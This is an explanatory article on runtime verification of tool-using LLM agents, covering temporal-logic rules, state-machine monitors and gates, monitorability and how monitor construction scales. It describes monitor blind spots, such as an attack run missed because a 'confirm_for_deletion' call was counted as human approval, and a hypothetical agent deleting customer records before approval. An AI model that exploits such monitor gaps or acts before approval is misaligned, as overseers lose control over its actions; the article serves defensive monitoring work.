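# Runtime verification of multi-step agent behaviour with finite-state machines and temporal constraints

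## What a runtime monitor is and how temporal rules are written

Runtime verification checks individual runs of a system against precisely stated rules. A program called a monitor reads what the system does step by step and reports whether the run has broken the rule, has permanently satisfied it, or has so far done neither. The system can be almost anything that leaves an observable record, such as a phone's operating system, a bank's payment software or a circuit board. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the field's research community to a 2001 workshop but notes that engineers were monitoring programs under other names long before that.

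Researchers now apply these methods to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses which software tools to call, with what arguments and in what order. Suppose a company's operations agent is allowed to search a database, ask a manager for approval and delete records. It deletes a table of customer records and obtains approval afterwards. The agent had permission to make each call, but it made them in the wrong order.

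A filter that inspects each call on its own cannot tell whether a deletion was approved first. In the runs "approve, delete" and "delete, approve", it receives the same deletion call with the same arguments, so it must make the same decision. If it allows the call, it misses the bad run, and if it blocks the call, the agent can never delete anything, even with approval. A better filter of this kind would not help, because only the history of the run shows whether approval came first.

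Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give two more such cases. A money transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a command to a physical device can be dangerous because of how recently the last one ran. They concede that some existing guardrails keep a little state and that a programmer can write a check on the history by hand, but they object that each application then has its own version, which is hard to audit or reuse. The order of calls can also matter when nothing harmful happens. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a framework for checking agents' procedure, describes two runs that a check on the final answer cannot distinguish, because both end in the same answer even though the agent searched and read files in one and retrieved nothing in the other.

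### Events, traces and monitors

An event is one recorded step of a system, such as a tool call, its result or an approval. A trace is the sequence of events in one run, and a prefix is the part of the trace that has happened so far. Rules refer to events through propositions, which are yes/no facts such as "this call deletes something". *Runtime Verification*, Bollig's lecture notes (2026), defines an event as the set of propositions that hold at that step, so a trace is a word whose letters are sets of propositions. The operations agent needs only three propositions, *approve*, *delete* and *other*, and exactly one of them holds at each event.

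Someone has to decide how raw tool calls become propositions, and any mistake in that translation carries over to the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues work through a recorded run that calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, in that order. Their translation drops the two read-only calls, turns confirm_for_deletion into an approval and turns delete into a destructive action. A rule that requires an earlier approval therefore raises no alarm, but the run comes from a collection that contains only attacks, so the monitor has missed one. A call with "confirm" in its name doesn't necessarily mean that a person consented, and the translated trace doesn't show whether anyone did. For the operations agent, *approve* should therefore record the manager's reply, not the agent's request.

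Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. An offline monitor reads a stored trace after the run is over, while an online monitor reads events one at a time during the run. Online monitoring is more constrained because a slow monitor slows the system down, and the monitor should not need to go back over the whole history at each step. An offline tool may read the trace backwards if that is convenient. *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) therefore observes that a tool that can work online can also work offline, but the reverse does not always hold.

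Bartocci and colleagues call an online monitor synchronous if the system pauses after each event until the monitor has processed it. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the system and may report a violation late, which is often useless when an agent deletes records. A gate is a monitor that the system waits for before running a tool call. It treats the proposed call as the next event, computes the resulting verdict, and allows the call only if that verdict is acceptable.

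Monitoring is easily confused with model checking and testing. Model checking examines every run that a mathematical model of the system permits, while a monitor examines only the run it observes and needs no model. Testing feeds a system chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. A monitor doesn't choose inputs, and it can stay attached for as long as the system operates.

### Temporal operators and five rules

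English is imprecise for rules about order. "No deletion without approval" leaves open whether one approval covers a hundred deletions, whether it expires, and whether an approval for one table covers another. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into program verification in 1977, requires the rule's author to choose one meaning. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Each formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first position. The original LTL operators refer only to the current and later positions. Past-time LTL adds corresponding operators for earlier positions.

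| Operator | Name | True at the current event when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at the following event |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later event |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later event |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every event from now up to that point |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds for ever |
| previously φ | previous | a preceding event exists and φ holds there |
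| once φ | once | φ holds now or held at some earlier event |
| φ since ψ | since | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every event after that |

The main temporal operator is until, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define in the standard way in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*: φ U ψ holds at position i if some position k ≥ i satisfies ψ and every position from i up to but excluding k satisfies φ. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for true U φ, and "always φ" is short for ¬F¬φ. Notation varies between authors, especially for past-time operators. Bollig writes P for "once" and defines the other temporal operators from strict versions of until and since, which ignore the current event.

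A rule that uses "next" can fail when a new kind of event is added to the log, even if the system's behaviour has not changed. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that should go from green to red. If someone adds the pedestrian button to the log, a press can fall between the two lights, and a rule that requires red at the very next event fails. The same can happen with an agent's log when a developer starts to record a new kind of call.

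Five rules for the operations agent show what the operators can and cannot express. The third rule needs two more propositions, *open* and *close*, for support tickets.

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No deletion before an approval | ¬delete W approve |
| R2 | Each approval permits one deletion | G(delete → previously (¬delete since approve)) |
| R3 | Every opened ticket is eventually closed | G(open → F close) |
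| R4 | Delete only within 10 minutes of an approval | G(delete → once[≤ 10 min] approve) |
| R5 | The approval must be for the same object | G ∀o (delete(o) → once approve(o)) |

R1 resembles a well-known rule that Bauer and colleagues monitor in C++ programs, ¬spawn U init, under which no thread may start before the program has finished initialising. R1 uses W instead of U because U would also require an approval to arrive at some point, so an agent that never deletes anything and never seeks approval would break the rule. R1 can also be written in past-time form as G(delete → once approve), which many people find easier to read. It means that whenever a deletion happens, an approval has happened.

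R1 is also very weak, since one approval on Monday morning permits every deletion for the rest of the week. R2 fixes this by requiring an approval since the last deletion. It can also be written with future operators as (¬delete W approve) ∧ G(delete → X(¬delete W approve)), which forbids any deletion before the first approval and, after each deletion, forbids another until the next approval. The English wording leaves open whether two approvals in a row permit one deletion or two. Both formal versions permit only one, because a second approval adds nothing while the first is unused.

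The bracket in R4 turns "once" into a metric operator, one with a limit on time or steps. A limit in steps doesn't let the logic express anything new, since in Bollig's definition "φ within the last D steps" is short for "φ now, or one event ago, or two events ago", and so on up to D. A limit in minutes requires a timestamp on every event in the trace, because an agent may make either two calls or two thousand in ten minutes.

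Unlike a propositional rule, R5 has a variable o that ranges over objects. Each event has to name the object it concerns, and the monitor in effect tracks the rule separately for each object. In R1 and R2, the fact *approve* is the same whether the manager approved deleting a scratch file or the customer table, so under those rules, approval to delete the file also permits deleting the table. The propositional form of R3 has the same gap, because closing any one ticket discharges the obligation for every ticket opened before it.

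### A state machine for R2

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and event. When the machine serves as a monitor, each state also has a verdict. Bollig calls a machine with such outputs a Moore machine, which is the textbook name. R2 needs three states. The agent has no unused approval in *Locked*, the starting state, and has one in *Unlocked*. The third state, *Violated*, is a trap, meaning that no event leads out of it.

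| Current state | approve | delete | other | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Unlocked | Violated | Locked | inconclusive |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | inconclusive |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

Take the trace approve, other, delete, other, delete. R1 and R2 part ways on it at once:

| Step | Event | R2 state afterwards | R2 verdict | R1 verdict |
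|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | Unlocked | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 2 | other | Unlocked | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 3 | delete | Locked | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 4 | other | Locked | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 5 | delete | Violated | violated | satisfied |

The monitor stores only the current state, not the trace, and does one table lookup per event however long the trace gets. This works because the rule does not let approvals accumulate. If ten approvals could be saved up for ten deletions, the monitor would need a separate state for every possible number of unused approvals, and the table would be finite only if that number were capped.

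The same table can also serve as a gate that checks each call before it runs. At step 5 the gate looks up the proposed deletion, finds that it leads to *Violated*, and blocks the call. The machine stays in *Locked*, and the agent can ask for a new approval. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors of this sort and gives a two-state machine for the rule that a program may send no message after it has read a file. Instead of a trap state, this machine has no entry for "send" once a file has been read, and the monitor must prevent any step that has no entry. Schneider's monitors terminate the offending program, but he remarks that replacing the unacceptable step with an acceptable one makes no material difference.

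The table for R2 is easy to draw by hand. Drawing by hand soon becomes unreliable for longer formulas, but algorithms can build the machine from the formula.

### Verdicts, safety and liveness

LTL describes infinite traces, and a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues bridge the gap by asking about all the ways in which the run could go on. For a prefix u and a rule φ, the verdict is

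- *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *violated* if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

With only two verdicts, a monitor for "no deletion ever" would have to report "true" until the first deletion. Leucker and Schallhart consider this misleading, since the very next event may break the rule. The third verdict avoids this premature answer. It also separates R1, which an approval satisfies permanently, from R2, which the next call may break even if the agent has complied so far. The verdicts *satisfied* and *violated* are final. Bollig's proof of this relies on the fact that whatever can follow a longer prefix is part of something that could have followed the shorter one, so a conclusion about all continuations still holds after any further event.

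This scheme can give awkward verdicts when an agent's run ends. If the agent shuts down with a ticket still open, the verdict on R3 is *inconclusive*, because the ticket could still have been closed had the run continued, although most managers would call it unclosed. Bartocci and colleagues describe alternatives that add two provisional verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", for runs that stop before reaching a final verdict.

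R3 is a liveness rule, and the other four are safety rules. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its standard form. A safety rule prohibits something bad that can't be undone, so any infinite trace that breaks the rule has a finite prefix with no continuation that obeys it. In R1, R2, R4 and R5, the shortest such prefix ends with a deletion. A liveness rule requires something good that always remains possible, so every finite prefix has at least one continuation that obeys the rule. R3 qualifies because the agent could still close every open ticket, however many there are. Some rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until", which also explains the two versions of R1, since ¬delete U approve combines the safety rule ¬delete W approve with the liveness rule F approve. They proved that every rule about single traces can be split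 into a safety part and a liveness part.

Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch the steps of a run and stop the one about to break a rule, as a gate does, it can enforce only safety rules. It must decide whether to refuse a call from the finite prefix it has seen, and no finite prefix violates a liveness rule. His analysis also implies that several gates for safety rules, running side by side, enforce all their rules together. A gate for a stricter rule enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, so a gate for R2 makes one for R1 redundant, but it blocks second deletions that R1 alone would allow.

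Adding a deadline can turn a liveness rule into a safety rule. In Schneider's example of the availability of a shared resource, no such monitor can enforce "nobody waits for ever", but "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" is violated at an identifiable moment. R3 also becomes a safety rule if tickets must close within 24 hours, and a monitor with a clock can then report the breach when the time runs out. A gate still cannot prevent the breach, because the agent violates the rule by failing to make a call, so there is no call to block.

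## Compiling an LTL formula into a state machine

Bauer and colleagues published an algorithm that converts any LTL formula into a table like the one for R2, with a verdict for every state. They define the three verdicts formally to specify when such a table is correct. Here, uσ is the prefix u followed by an infinite continuation σ. The verdict on a formula φ after u, written [u ⊨ φ], is ⊤ (satisfied) if uσ ⊨ φ for every σ, ⊥ (violated) if uσ ⊨ φ for no σ, and ? (inconclusive) otherwise.

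LTL with these verdicts is called LTL₃. A monitor can't apply the definition directly, because it would have to check infinitely many continuations, each infinitely long. The algorithm instead analyses all continuations before the run starts and stores the resulting verdicts in the states of a finite machine. Bauer and colleagues prove that after any prefix u, the machine is in a state whose verdict is [u ⊨ φ].

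### Büchi automata for R1 and its negation

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it is in an accepting state when the word ends. Infinite traces don't end, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts a trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. It consists of a set of possible events, a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a set of accepting states and a transition function. The transition function may be nondeterministic, meaning it gives a set of possible next states for each state and event. If the set has several members, the automaton has several runs on the same trace. If the set is empty, the run cannot continue. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one run passes through accepting states infinitely often.

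Programs that translate LTL into Büchi automata split each temporal operator into a condition on the current event and a condition on the rest of the trace. R1 (¬delete W approve) holds if the current event is an approval, or if it is not a deletion and R1 holds from the next event. Two states are enough to represent R1: p0, where the rest of the trace must still satisfy R1, and p1, where nothing remains to check.

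The algorithm also needs an automaton for the traces that break R1. Complementing a Büchi automaton is awkward, so Bauer and colleagues negate the formula and translate the result. The negation of R1 is ¬approve U (delete ∧ ¬approve), which is true of a trace when a deletion occurs with no approval before it or in the same step. The automaton stays in state n0 until that deletion, then moves to n1.

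| Formula | State | approve | delete | other | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | p0 (initial) | p0 or p1 | run dies | p0 | yes |
| R1 | p1 | p1 | p1 | p1 | yes |
| not R1 | n0 (initial) | run dies | n0 or n1 | n0 | no |
| not R1 | n1 | n1 | n1 | n1 | yes |

State p0 is accepting because an agent that never deletes anything and never gets an approval obeys R1. State n0 is non-accepting for the same reason. The entries with two states come from the splitting. An approval is "not a deletion", so the machine may stay in p0, and it is also the approval in R1, so the machine may move to p1.

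### From two automata to one monitor

The algorithm next tests every state for emptiness. A state is empty if the automaton accepts no infinite trace when started there. The test searches for a path from the state to a cycle that contains an accepting state, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton. All four states are non-empty, because the automaton can loop on *other* forever from p0, it can reach n1 from n0 by a deletion, and it accepts every trace from p1 and n1.

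The results allow the algorithm to treat both machines as ordinary automata on finite words. It drops the condition about infinitely many visits and makes a state accepting exactly when the state passed the emptiness test. The new automaton for R1 then accepts a prefix u if some run on u ends in a state from which success is still possible, or in other words if u has at least one continuation that obeys R1. The automaton for the negation accepts u if at least one continuation breaks R1. The verdict follows from the two answers:

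- if the automaton for R1 rejects u, no continuation obeys the rule, and the verdict is ⊥;
- if the automaton for the negation rejects u, no continuation breaks the rule, and the verdict is ⊤;
- if both accept u, the verdict is ?.

They can't both reject, since every continuation either obeys R1 or breaks it.

To handle each event with one table lookup, a monitor needs deterministic machines, which have exactly one next state for each event. The textbook subset construction produces them. Each state of the deterministic machine is the set of all states that the nondeterministic one could be in, and the empty set means that no run can continue. This step has to come after the conversion to automata on finite words, because those always have a deterministic equivalent and some Büchi automata do not. The machine for R1 starts in {p0}. An approval leads to {p0, p1}, and a later deletion ends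 the run that stayed in p0, which leaves {p1}. In the machine for the negation, a deletion leads from {n0} to {n0, n1}, and a later approval leaves {n1}.

The two deterministic machines then run side by side as one, whose states are pairs. Five pairs are reachable from the start.

| Pair | approve | delete | other | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: {p0} and {n0} | B | D | A | ? |
| B: {p0, p1} and ∅ | B | C | B | ⊤ |
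| C: {p1} and ∅ | C | C | C | ⊤ |
| D: ∅ and {n0, n1} | E | D | D | ⊥ |
| E: ∅ and {n1} | E | E | E | ⊥ |

This is already a correct Moore machine, but it is larger than it needs to be. B and C give the same verdict now and after every possible future, and so do D and E. Minimisation merges such states, and three remain:

| Current state | approve | delete | other | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
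| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting | inconclusive |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved | satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | violated |

No deterministic machine with fewer states gives the right verdict on every prefix. This machine has two trap states, unlike the one for R2, and the operator can detach the monitor once the machine enters either.

Bauer and colleagues obtain a machine of the same shape for their C++ rule ¬spawn U init, although that rule uses "until" and R1 uses "weak until". If R1 used "until" instead (¬delete U approve), state p0 would be non-accepting and n0 accepting, but all four states would still pass the emptiness test, so the rest of the construction would be the same. The two versions of R1 differ only on runs in which neither approval nor deletion ever happens, and no finite prefix can show that a run is of this kind.

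The program LTL3 Tools implements the whole procedure. Its ltl2mon script takes a formula and prints the state machine, with states coloured red, green and yellow for the three verdicts. The input language has no weak until operator, so R1 must be written as "always ¬delete, or ¬delete until approve".

### Early detection

R1 makes the emptiness test look like a formality. The test matters more for a rule whose demands can come into conflict. Suppose an agent has to send a report at some point, and must never send anything once it has locked its outbox:

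F send ∧ G(lock → G ¬send)

If the agent locks the outbox before it has sent anything, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because its first half requires a send and its second half now forbids one. But no forbidden call has happened yet, so a monitor that waits for one will report nothing.

The Büchi automaton for this rule has a state for "locked, nothing sent", which loops on *other* and *lock* and has no transition on *send*. The state is not accepting, because the required report has not been sent, and no accepting state is reachable from it. It therefore fails the emptiness test, so the finite automaton rejects every prefix that ends there, and the monitor reports ⊥ as soon as the lock occurs. Without the test, the monitor would report the violation only at a later *send*, and would never report it if the agent sent nothing.

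Monitors that take possible continuations into account are called anticipatory. By definition, an LTL₃ monitor detects a violation at the shortest prefix that makes it certain. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a similar example about buying a ticket, in which a monitor that checks only the prefix may have to wait until the trace ends to detect that the agent has chosen the wrong ticket. The difference is even larger for a gate. An anticipatory gate refuses the call that locks the outbox, so the agent can still send the report and lock the outbox afterwards. A gate that reacts only to forbidden sends allows the lock, after which no sequence of calls can satisfy the formula.

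The example also shows why a monitor can't compute the verdict on a rule from the verdicts on its parts. After *lock*, F send is inconclusive on its own because a send might still come, and G(lock → G ¬send) is inconclusive because the agent might never send anything. Their conjunction is already violated, because the first formula requires a send and the second now forbids one.

Some earlier monitor generators followed the syntax of the formula more closely and reported a violation only when the prefix itself contained a full explanation of it. Moshe Vardi and Orna Kupferman call such prefixes informative. Bauer and colleagues object that the time of the alarm then depends on how the rule is written. Their examples, adapted to the operations agent, are G ¬delete, G(¬delete ∨ X false) and G(¬delete ∨ F false). All three forbid every deletion, because "false" never holds. A monitor that looks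 for informative prefixes reports a deletion at once under the first formula, one event late under the second and never under the third. An LTL₃ monitor reports it at once under all three. Bauer and colleagues concede that it can be harder to explain to a user why no continuation of an uninformative prefix can satisfy the formula.

The monitor can fail to report a violation that is already inevitable, because it gives the verdict ⊥ only when every infinite continuation violates the formula, including continuations that the system could never produce. If an agent has no tool for sending reports, F send can never be satisfied, yet the verdict stays inconclusive. Bollig defines a stronger monitor that also takes a model of the system, expressed as another Büchi automaton, and gives a final verdict as soon as the observed events and the model together determine it. A complete model of an agent's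 behaviour is rarely available, but a list of the tools it can call would help in this example.

### How large the machine gets

Translating a formula of length n into Büchi automata can produce a number of states exponential in n, and the subset construction can add a second exponential, because a set of m states has 2^m subsets. The final machine can therefore have on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Minimisation doesn't always help, since Kupferman and Vardi proved that for some formulas even the smallest deterministic machine is doubly exponential in size. Each extra proposition also doubles the number of possible events and the number of columns in the table, unless the designer rules out some combinations. The operations agent does this by letting exactly one proposition hold at a time.

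All of this work happens once, during construction, before the run starts. During the run, each event still takes a single lookup, so a machine with a million states is about as fast as one with three, as long as the table fits in memory.

Bauer and colleagues measured the size of real monitors using a public collection of specifications that Matthew Dwyer and others had gathered in a survey of practice. Of its 447 entries, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of these were usable formulas. For 43 of the 97, the machine had a single state with the verdict ?, so no finite record can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated. (*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, from 2025, cites the same count as a reason to look for other kinds of verdict.) The other 54 machines each had a number of states in the same range as the length of the formula, and almost all had fewer than 100 states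 and transitions in total. Each was also smaller than the pair of Büchi automata it was built from.

Their software can skip the subset construction and instead track, during the run, the set of states that the nondeterministic automata could be in. This avoids the second exponential but takes more work per event. On the 54 formulas, the finished machine also took less space than the automata that this shortcut keeps in memory, so the shortcut is mainly useful when the finished machine would be too large to build.

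The small sizes come from single rules of a few operators each and don't carry over to long formulas. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) extracted the constraints that event logs of real business processes appeared to follow, and joined all the constraints for each log into one formula. Pairing these formulas with traces from the logs gave 3,637 monitoring tasks, each with a limit of 180 seconds. Monitors based on compiled automata finished 2,621 tasks with either of two modern libraries. Nearly all the failures happened during construction, before the monitor had read an event. The logic in this study describes runs that end and has four verdicts, but the construction is subject to the same double-exponential growth.

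One remedy is to compile each constraint separately and run the machines side by side, so that their sizes add up instead of multiplying. However, separate monitors can't detect early that the rules can no longer all be satisfied. If one monitor checks F send and another checks G(lock → G ¬send), both stay inconclusive when the agent locks its outbox before sending anything, even though one of the rules must now be violated. A team with forty rules could group them and compile together only those that mention the same calls, because rules with no events in common are less likely to conflict.

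### Limiting the blow-up to the unbounded part

Some rules need a very large state machine because they refer to many recent steps, which has little to do with "always" or "until". For example, a cache might have to report a hit whenever the current input has occurred within the last 100 steps. The formula is short, but a deterministic machine needs a separate state for every combination of inputs that those steps could have contained. Finkbeiner and Kuhtz start from this example in *Monitor Circuits for LTL with Bounded and Unbounded Future* and observe that a monitor can store the last 100 inputs and look at them instead of encoding them in its states.

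Finkbeiner and Kuhtz build monitors as hardware circuits, so they measure size in flip-flops, the components that store a circuit's bits, rather than in states. Because k flip-flops can represent 2^k states, the usual construction needs exponentially many flip-flops in the worst case, which corresponds to a doubly exponential number of states. The IEEE standard for the specification language PSL therefore recommends monitoring only a restricted "simple subset" of the language. Finkbeiner and Kuhtz wanted to lift this restriction where possible.

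Their method gives every subformula a horizon, the number of steps into the future on which its truth can depend. A plain proposition has horizon 0, X φ adds one step to the horizon of φ, and F without a limit has an infinite horizon. Consider the rule that each deletion must have a log entry within three steps:

G(delete → F[≤ 3 steps] log)

The part inside the brackets is bounded, with horizon 3, while the G around it is unbounded. The circuit stores the last three values of *delete* and *log* in a pipeline of six flip-flops, and at each step logic gates evaluate the bounded part over the pipeline and the current event. A single proposition b stands for the result, so only G b remains to be compiled into an automaton. This automaton runs three steps behind the trace because the value of b at each position is known only three steps later, and further gates compute what the automaton's output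 would be at the current position.

The construction is now exponential only in the part of the formula that remains after propositions replace the bounded parts. If that part belongs to the simple subset, as G b does, the number of gates is at most quadratic in the length of the formula times its largest finite horizon.

In their measurements, a rule that requires four events in sequence, with at most two steps of waiting between consecutive events, needed 8 flip-flops and 114 signals with their construction, compared with 514 flip-flops and 10,746 signals with the direct construction. For the largest version of the cache rule, the direct construction produced no circuit, while theirs needed 21 flip-flops at a limit of two steps and 515 at a limit of 40. Limits can also make a circuit larger, however. One rule about a chain of six events needed 89,339 signals with limits of 80 steps and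 5,792 with no limits.

The circuits also differ from an LTL₃ monitor in how they evaluate prefixes. They use a convention for truncated traces under which a formula can fail on a prefix even though some continuation would satisfy it, so a negative result is not always final.

### Rewriting the formula at each event

Formula progression avoids the construction altogether. The monitor stores a formula that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and after every event it rewrites that formula. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, use progression to monitor systems such as cars, whose components each see only some of the events. With P(φ) for the result of rewriting φ after the current event, the main rules are as follows:

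- a proposition becomes ⊤ if it holds at the event and ⊥ if it doesn't;
- "not", "and" and "or" stay in place, and the rules apply to their parts;
- X φ becomes φ;
- G φ becomes P(φ) ∧ G φ, and F φ becomes P(φ) ∨ F φ;
- φ U ψ becomes P(ψ) ∨ (P(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Weak until follows the same pattern as until. If the event is *other*, R1 becomes ⊥ ∨ (⊤ ∧ R1), which simplifies to R1. An approval turns R1 into ⊤, and a deletion turns it into ⊥. The formulas R1, ⊤ and ⊥ correspond to the states *Waiting*, *Approved* and *Violated*. In general, as Winkler and colleagues note, a formula has only finitely many rewritten versions if they are suitably simplified, and each matches a state of the automaton. Progression in effect builds the machine one state at a time, and only along the trace that occurs.

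Bauer and Falcone state that the method yields the three LTL₃ verdicts, where ⊤ means satisfied, ⊥ means violated and any other formula means inconclusive. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, checked this claim in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They proved that, for every LTL formula and every finite prefix, the prefix definitively satisfies the formula if and only if progression turns the formula into one that is true of every trace, and definitively violates it if and only if progression turns it into one that is false of every trace.

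The theorem comes with a condition that Bauer and Falcone had left unstated. A formula can be true of every trace without looking like ⊤, and the monitor has to recognise it anyway. Amjad and colleagues give the example X a ∨ X ¬a, which is certain to hold before any event has arrived. A simplifier that recognises only tautologies about a single event will not notice until one event later, when progression has turned the formula into a ∨ ¬a. The rule about the outbox shows how much can depend on this. After *lock*, progression yields

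F send ∧ G ¬send ∧ G(lock → G ¬send)

The first two parts contradict each other, so the verdict should be ⊥. A simple simplifier leaves the formula unchanged, so the monitor keeps reporting ?, forever if no *send* arrives. Progression with weak simplification never gives a wrong final verdict, but it can miss verdicts that the emptiness test would reach early.

To keep early detection, the monitor must check at each event whether any trace satisfies the current formula and whether any trace violates it. These checks take a lot of computation in the worst case. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026), an extended version of the 2024 paper, therefore presents the theorem as a description of the right answer and leaves the implementer to choose between complete checks and fast ones.

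The formula can also grow. One rewriting step may double its length, so without simplification it can grow exponentially with the number of events. Bauer and Falcone report that simplification usually prevents this in practice. But in the experiments of *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), which used traces of 100 events and rules that range over objects, progressed formulas grew along the trace in some cases, while an automata-based monitor stayed roughly the same size. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) points out, however, that progression needs no translation step and allows the rule to change during the run, which would suit an agent whose user adds a restriction halfway through a task.

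Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using progression with complete checks. They also tried a combination that starts monitoring by progression while a second thread builds the automaton, and switches over if the automaton is ready in time. On the business-process tasks the results were:

| Method | Tasks finished, of 3,637 | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled automaton (Spot library) | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
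| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

The medians cover different sets of tasks, since progression also finished many of the hard ones. A second collection contained formulas from a synthesis competition. On the tasks in it that both methods finished, progression took about twice as long on average as the automaton. Progression spent 62% of its time checking satisfiability. When it timed out and the automaton did not, the final verdict was always permanent, probably because it is harder for the solver to prove that no suitable continuation exists than to find one.

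Their comparison covers one trace at a time, which favours progression. A company that runs the same agent thousands of times a day under the same rules can compile them once and reuse the machine for every run, so an hour of compiling may still be worthwhile. For short rules such as R1 and R2, the choice hardly matters, because the compiled machine has three states and progression passes through the same three.

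## Rules that no finite record can decide

R3, G(open → F close), requires that every opened ticket is eventually closed. This is an ordinary requirement, but the compiled monitor for it is useless because its verdict is inconclusive after every prefix. However long the record of the agent's work, the agent could still close a ticket and never open another, which would satisfy R3, or open a ticket and never close anything again, which would violate it.

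The construction from formula to machine gives the same result. The Büchi automaton for R3 has one state for "nothing open" and one for "something open", and both pass the emptiness test because a closing can always follow. The automaton for the negation can leave its initial state when a ticket is opened, and then accepts only if that ticket is never closed. It can also stay in the initial state, so every prefix has a run that ends there, and a violation is still possible from that state. Both finite automata therefore accept every prefix, every pair of states has the verdict ?, and minimisation merges all the pairs into a single state that loops on every event.

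In an experiment on the 97 formulas in Dwyer's collection, the same thing happened to 43. Mascle, Neider and colleagues repeated the experiment in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* and listed each formula's type. They labelled 32 of the 43 as response rules, which, like R3, require one event to be followed by another.

### Monitorability

Kupferman and Vardi call a prefix *good* if its verdict is "satisfied" and *bad* if its verdict is "violated". Bauer and colleagues add a third kind: a prefix is *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, or in other words if

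for every prefix u there is a finite v such that uv is good or bad.

Every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly for R3. R2 also stays inconclusive while the agent complies, but it is monitorable because two deletions in a row at any point would violate it. A final verdict always remains reachable for a monitorable rule, but a well-behaved run may never reach one.

All safety rules are monitorable, because any prefix u either already decides the rule or can be extended to a prefix that does. If no continuation of u breaks the rule, u is already good. Otherwise some infinite continuation breaks it, and by the definition of safety that trace has a bad prefix. If the bad prefix is longer than u, it is an extension of u that decides the rule. If it isn't, u itself is bad, since every extension of a bad prefix is bad. The argument doesn't depend on LTL, so it covers R4 and R5 as well as R1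 and R2.

Co-safety rules are the duals of safety rules. Every trace that satisfies a co-safety rule has a good prefix. For example, a single send permanently satisfies F send. The negation of a co-safety rule is a safety rule with good and bad prefixes swapped, so the same proof applies. F send is also a liveness rule, so liveness alone doesn't make a rule unmonitorable. R3 is unmonitorable because each new ticket renews the obligation, so closing a ticket never permanently satisfies the rule.

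Some monitorable rules are neither safety nor co-safety rules. Bauer and colleagues prove this with the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. If p means "the agent drafts", q "the agent waits" and r "the agent submits", the rule requires the agent either to submit eventually, only drafting or waiting until then, or to draft for ever.

- An agent that drafts for ever satisfies the rule, but no finite part of its run is good, because it might still do something forbidden. The rule is therefore not a co-safety rule.
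- An agent that waits for ever breaks the rule, but no finite part of its run is bad, because it might still submit. The rule is therefore not a safety rule.
- After any undecided prefix, a submission makes the prefix good, and an event that is none of the three makes it bad. The rule therefore has no ugly prefix.

If a monitor for a safety rule never reaches a verdict, the run complies with the rule. This inference fails here, because the monitor never reaches a verdict on either the endless drafting or the endless waiting, and only the drafting complies.

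Bauer (2010) shows in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* that combining monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" always yields a monitorable rule. After any prefix, some extension settles the first rule and a further extension settles the second. Both verdicts are final, so the combination is settled too.

A monitorable rule can still have an almost useless monitor. R2 ∧ R3 is monitorable because an unapproved deletion can violate it at any time, yet its monitor never reports anything about tickets. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) gives an extreme case. Extending any rule to forbid an additional event that is listed as possible but never occurs makes the rule monitorable. The resulting monitor only waits for that event.

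A program can check whether a rule is monitorable by compiling it into a finite-state machine and looking for an inconclusive state from which no path leads to a final verdict. The search is fast relative to the machine's size, but that size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Bauer argues that the question is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas, which means that memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough to answer it. Diekert and colleagues give the same result for rules written as Büchi automata but list the LTL case as open, with exponential memory as the best known upper bound. Both papers give PSPACE-hardness as a lower bound, so a quick test on the formula's syntax is very unlikely to exist. This hardly matters for rules with a few operators, which compile in a fraction of a second.

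### Three runs and seven verdicts

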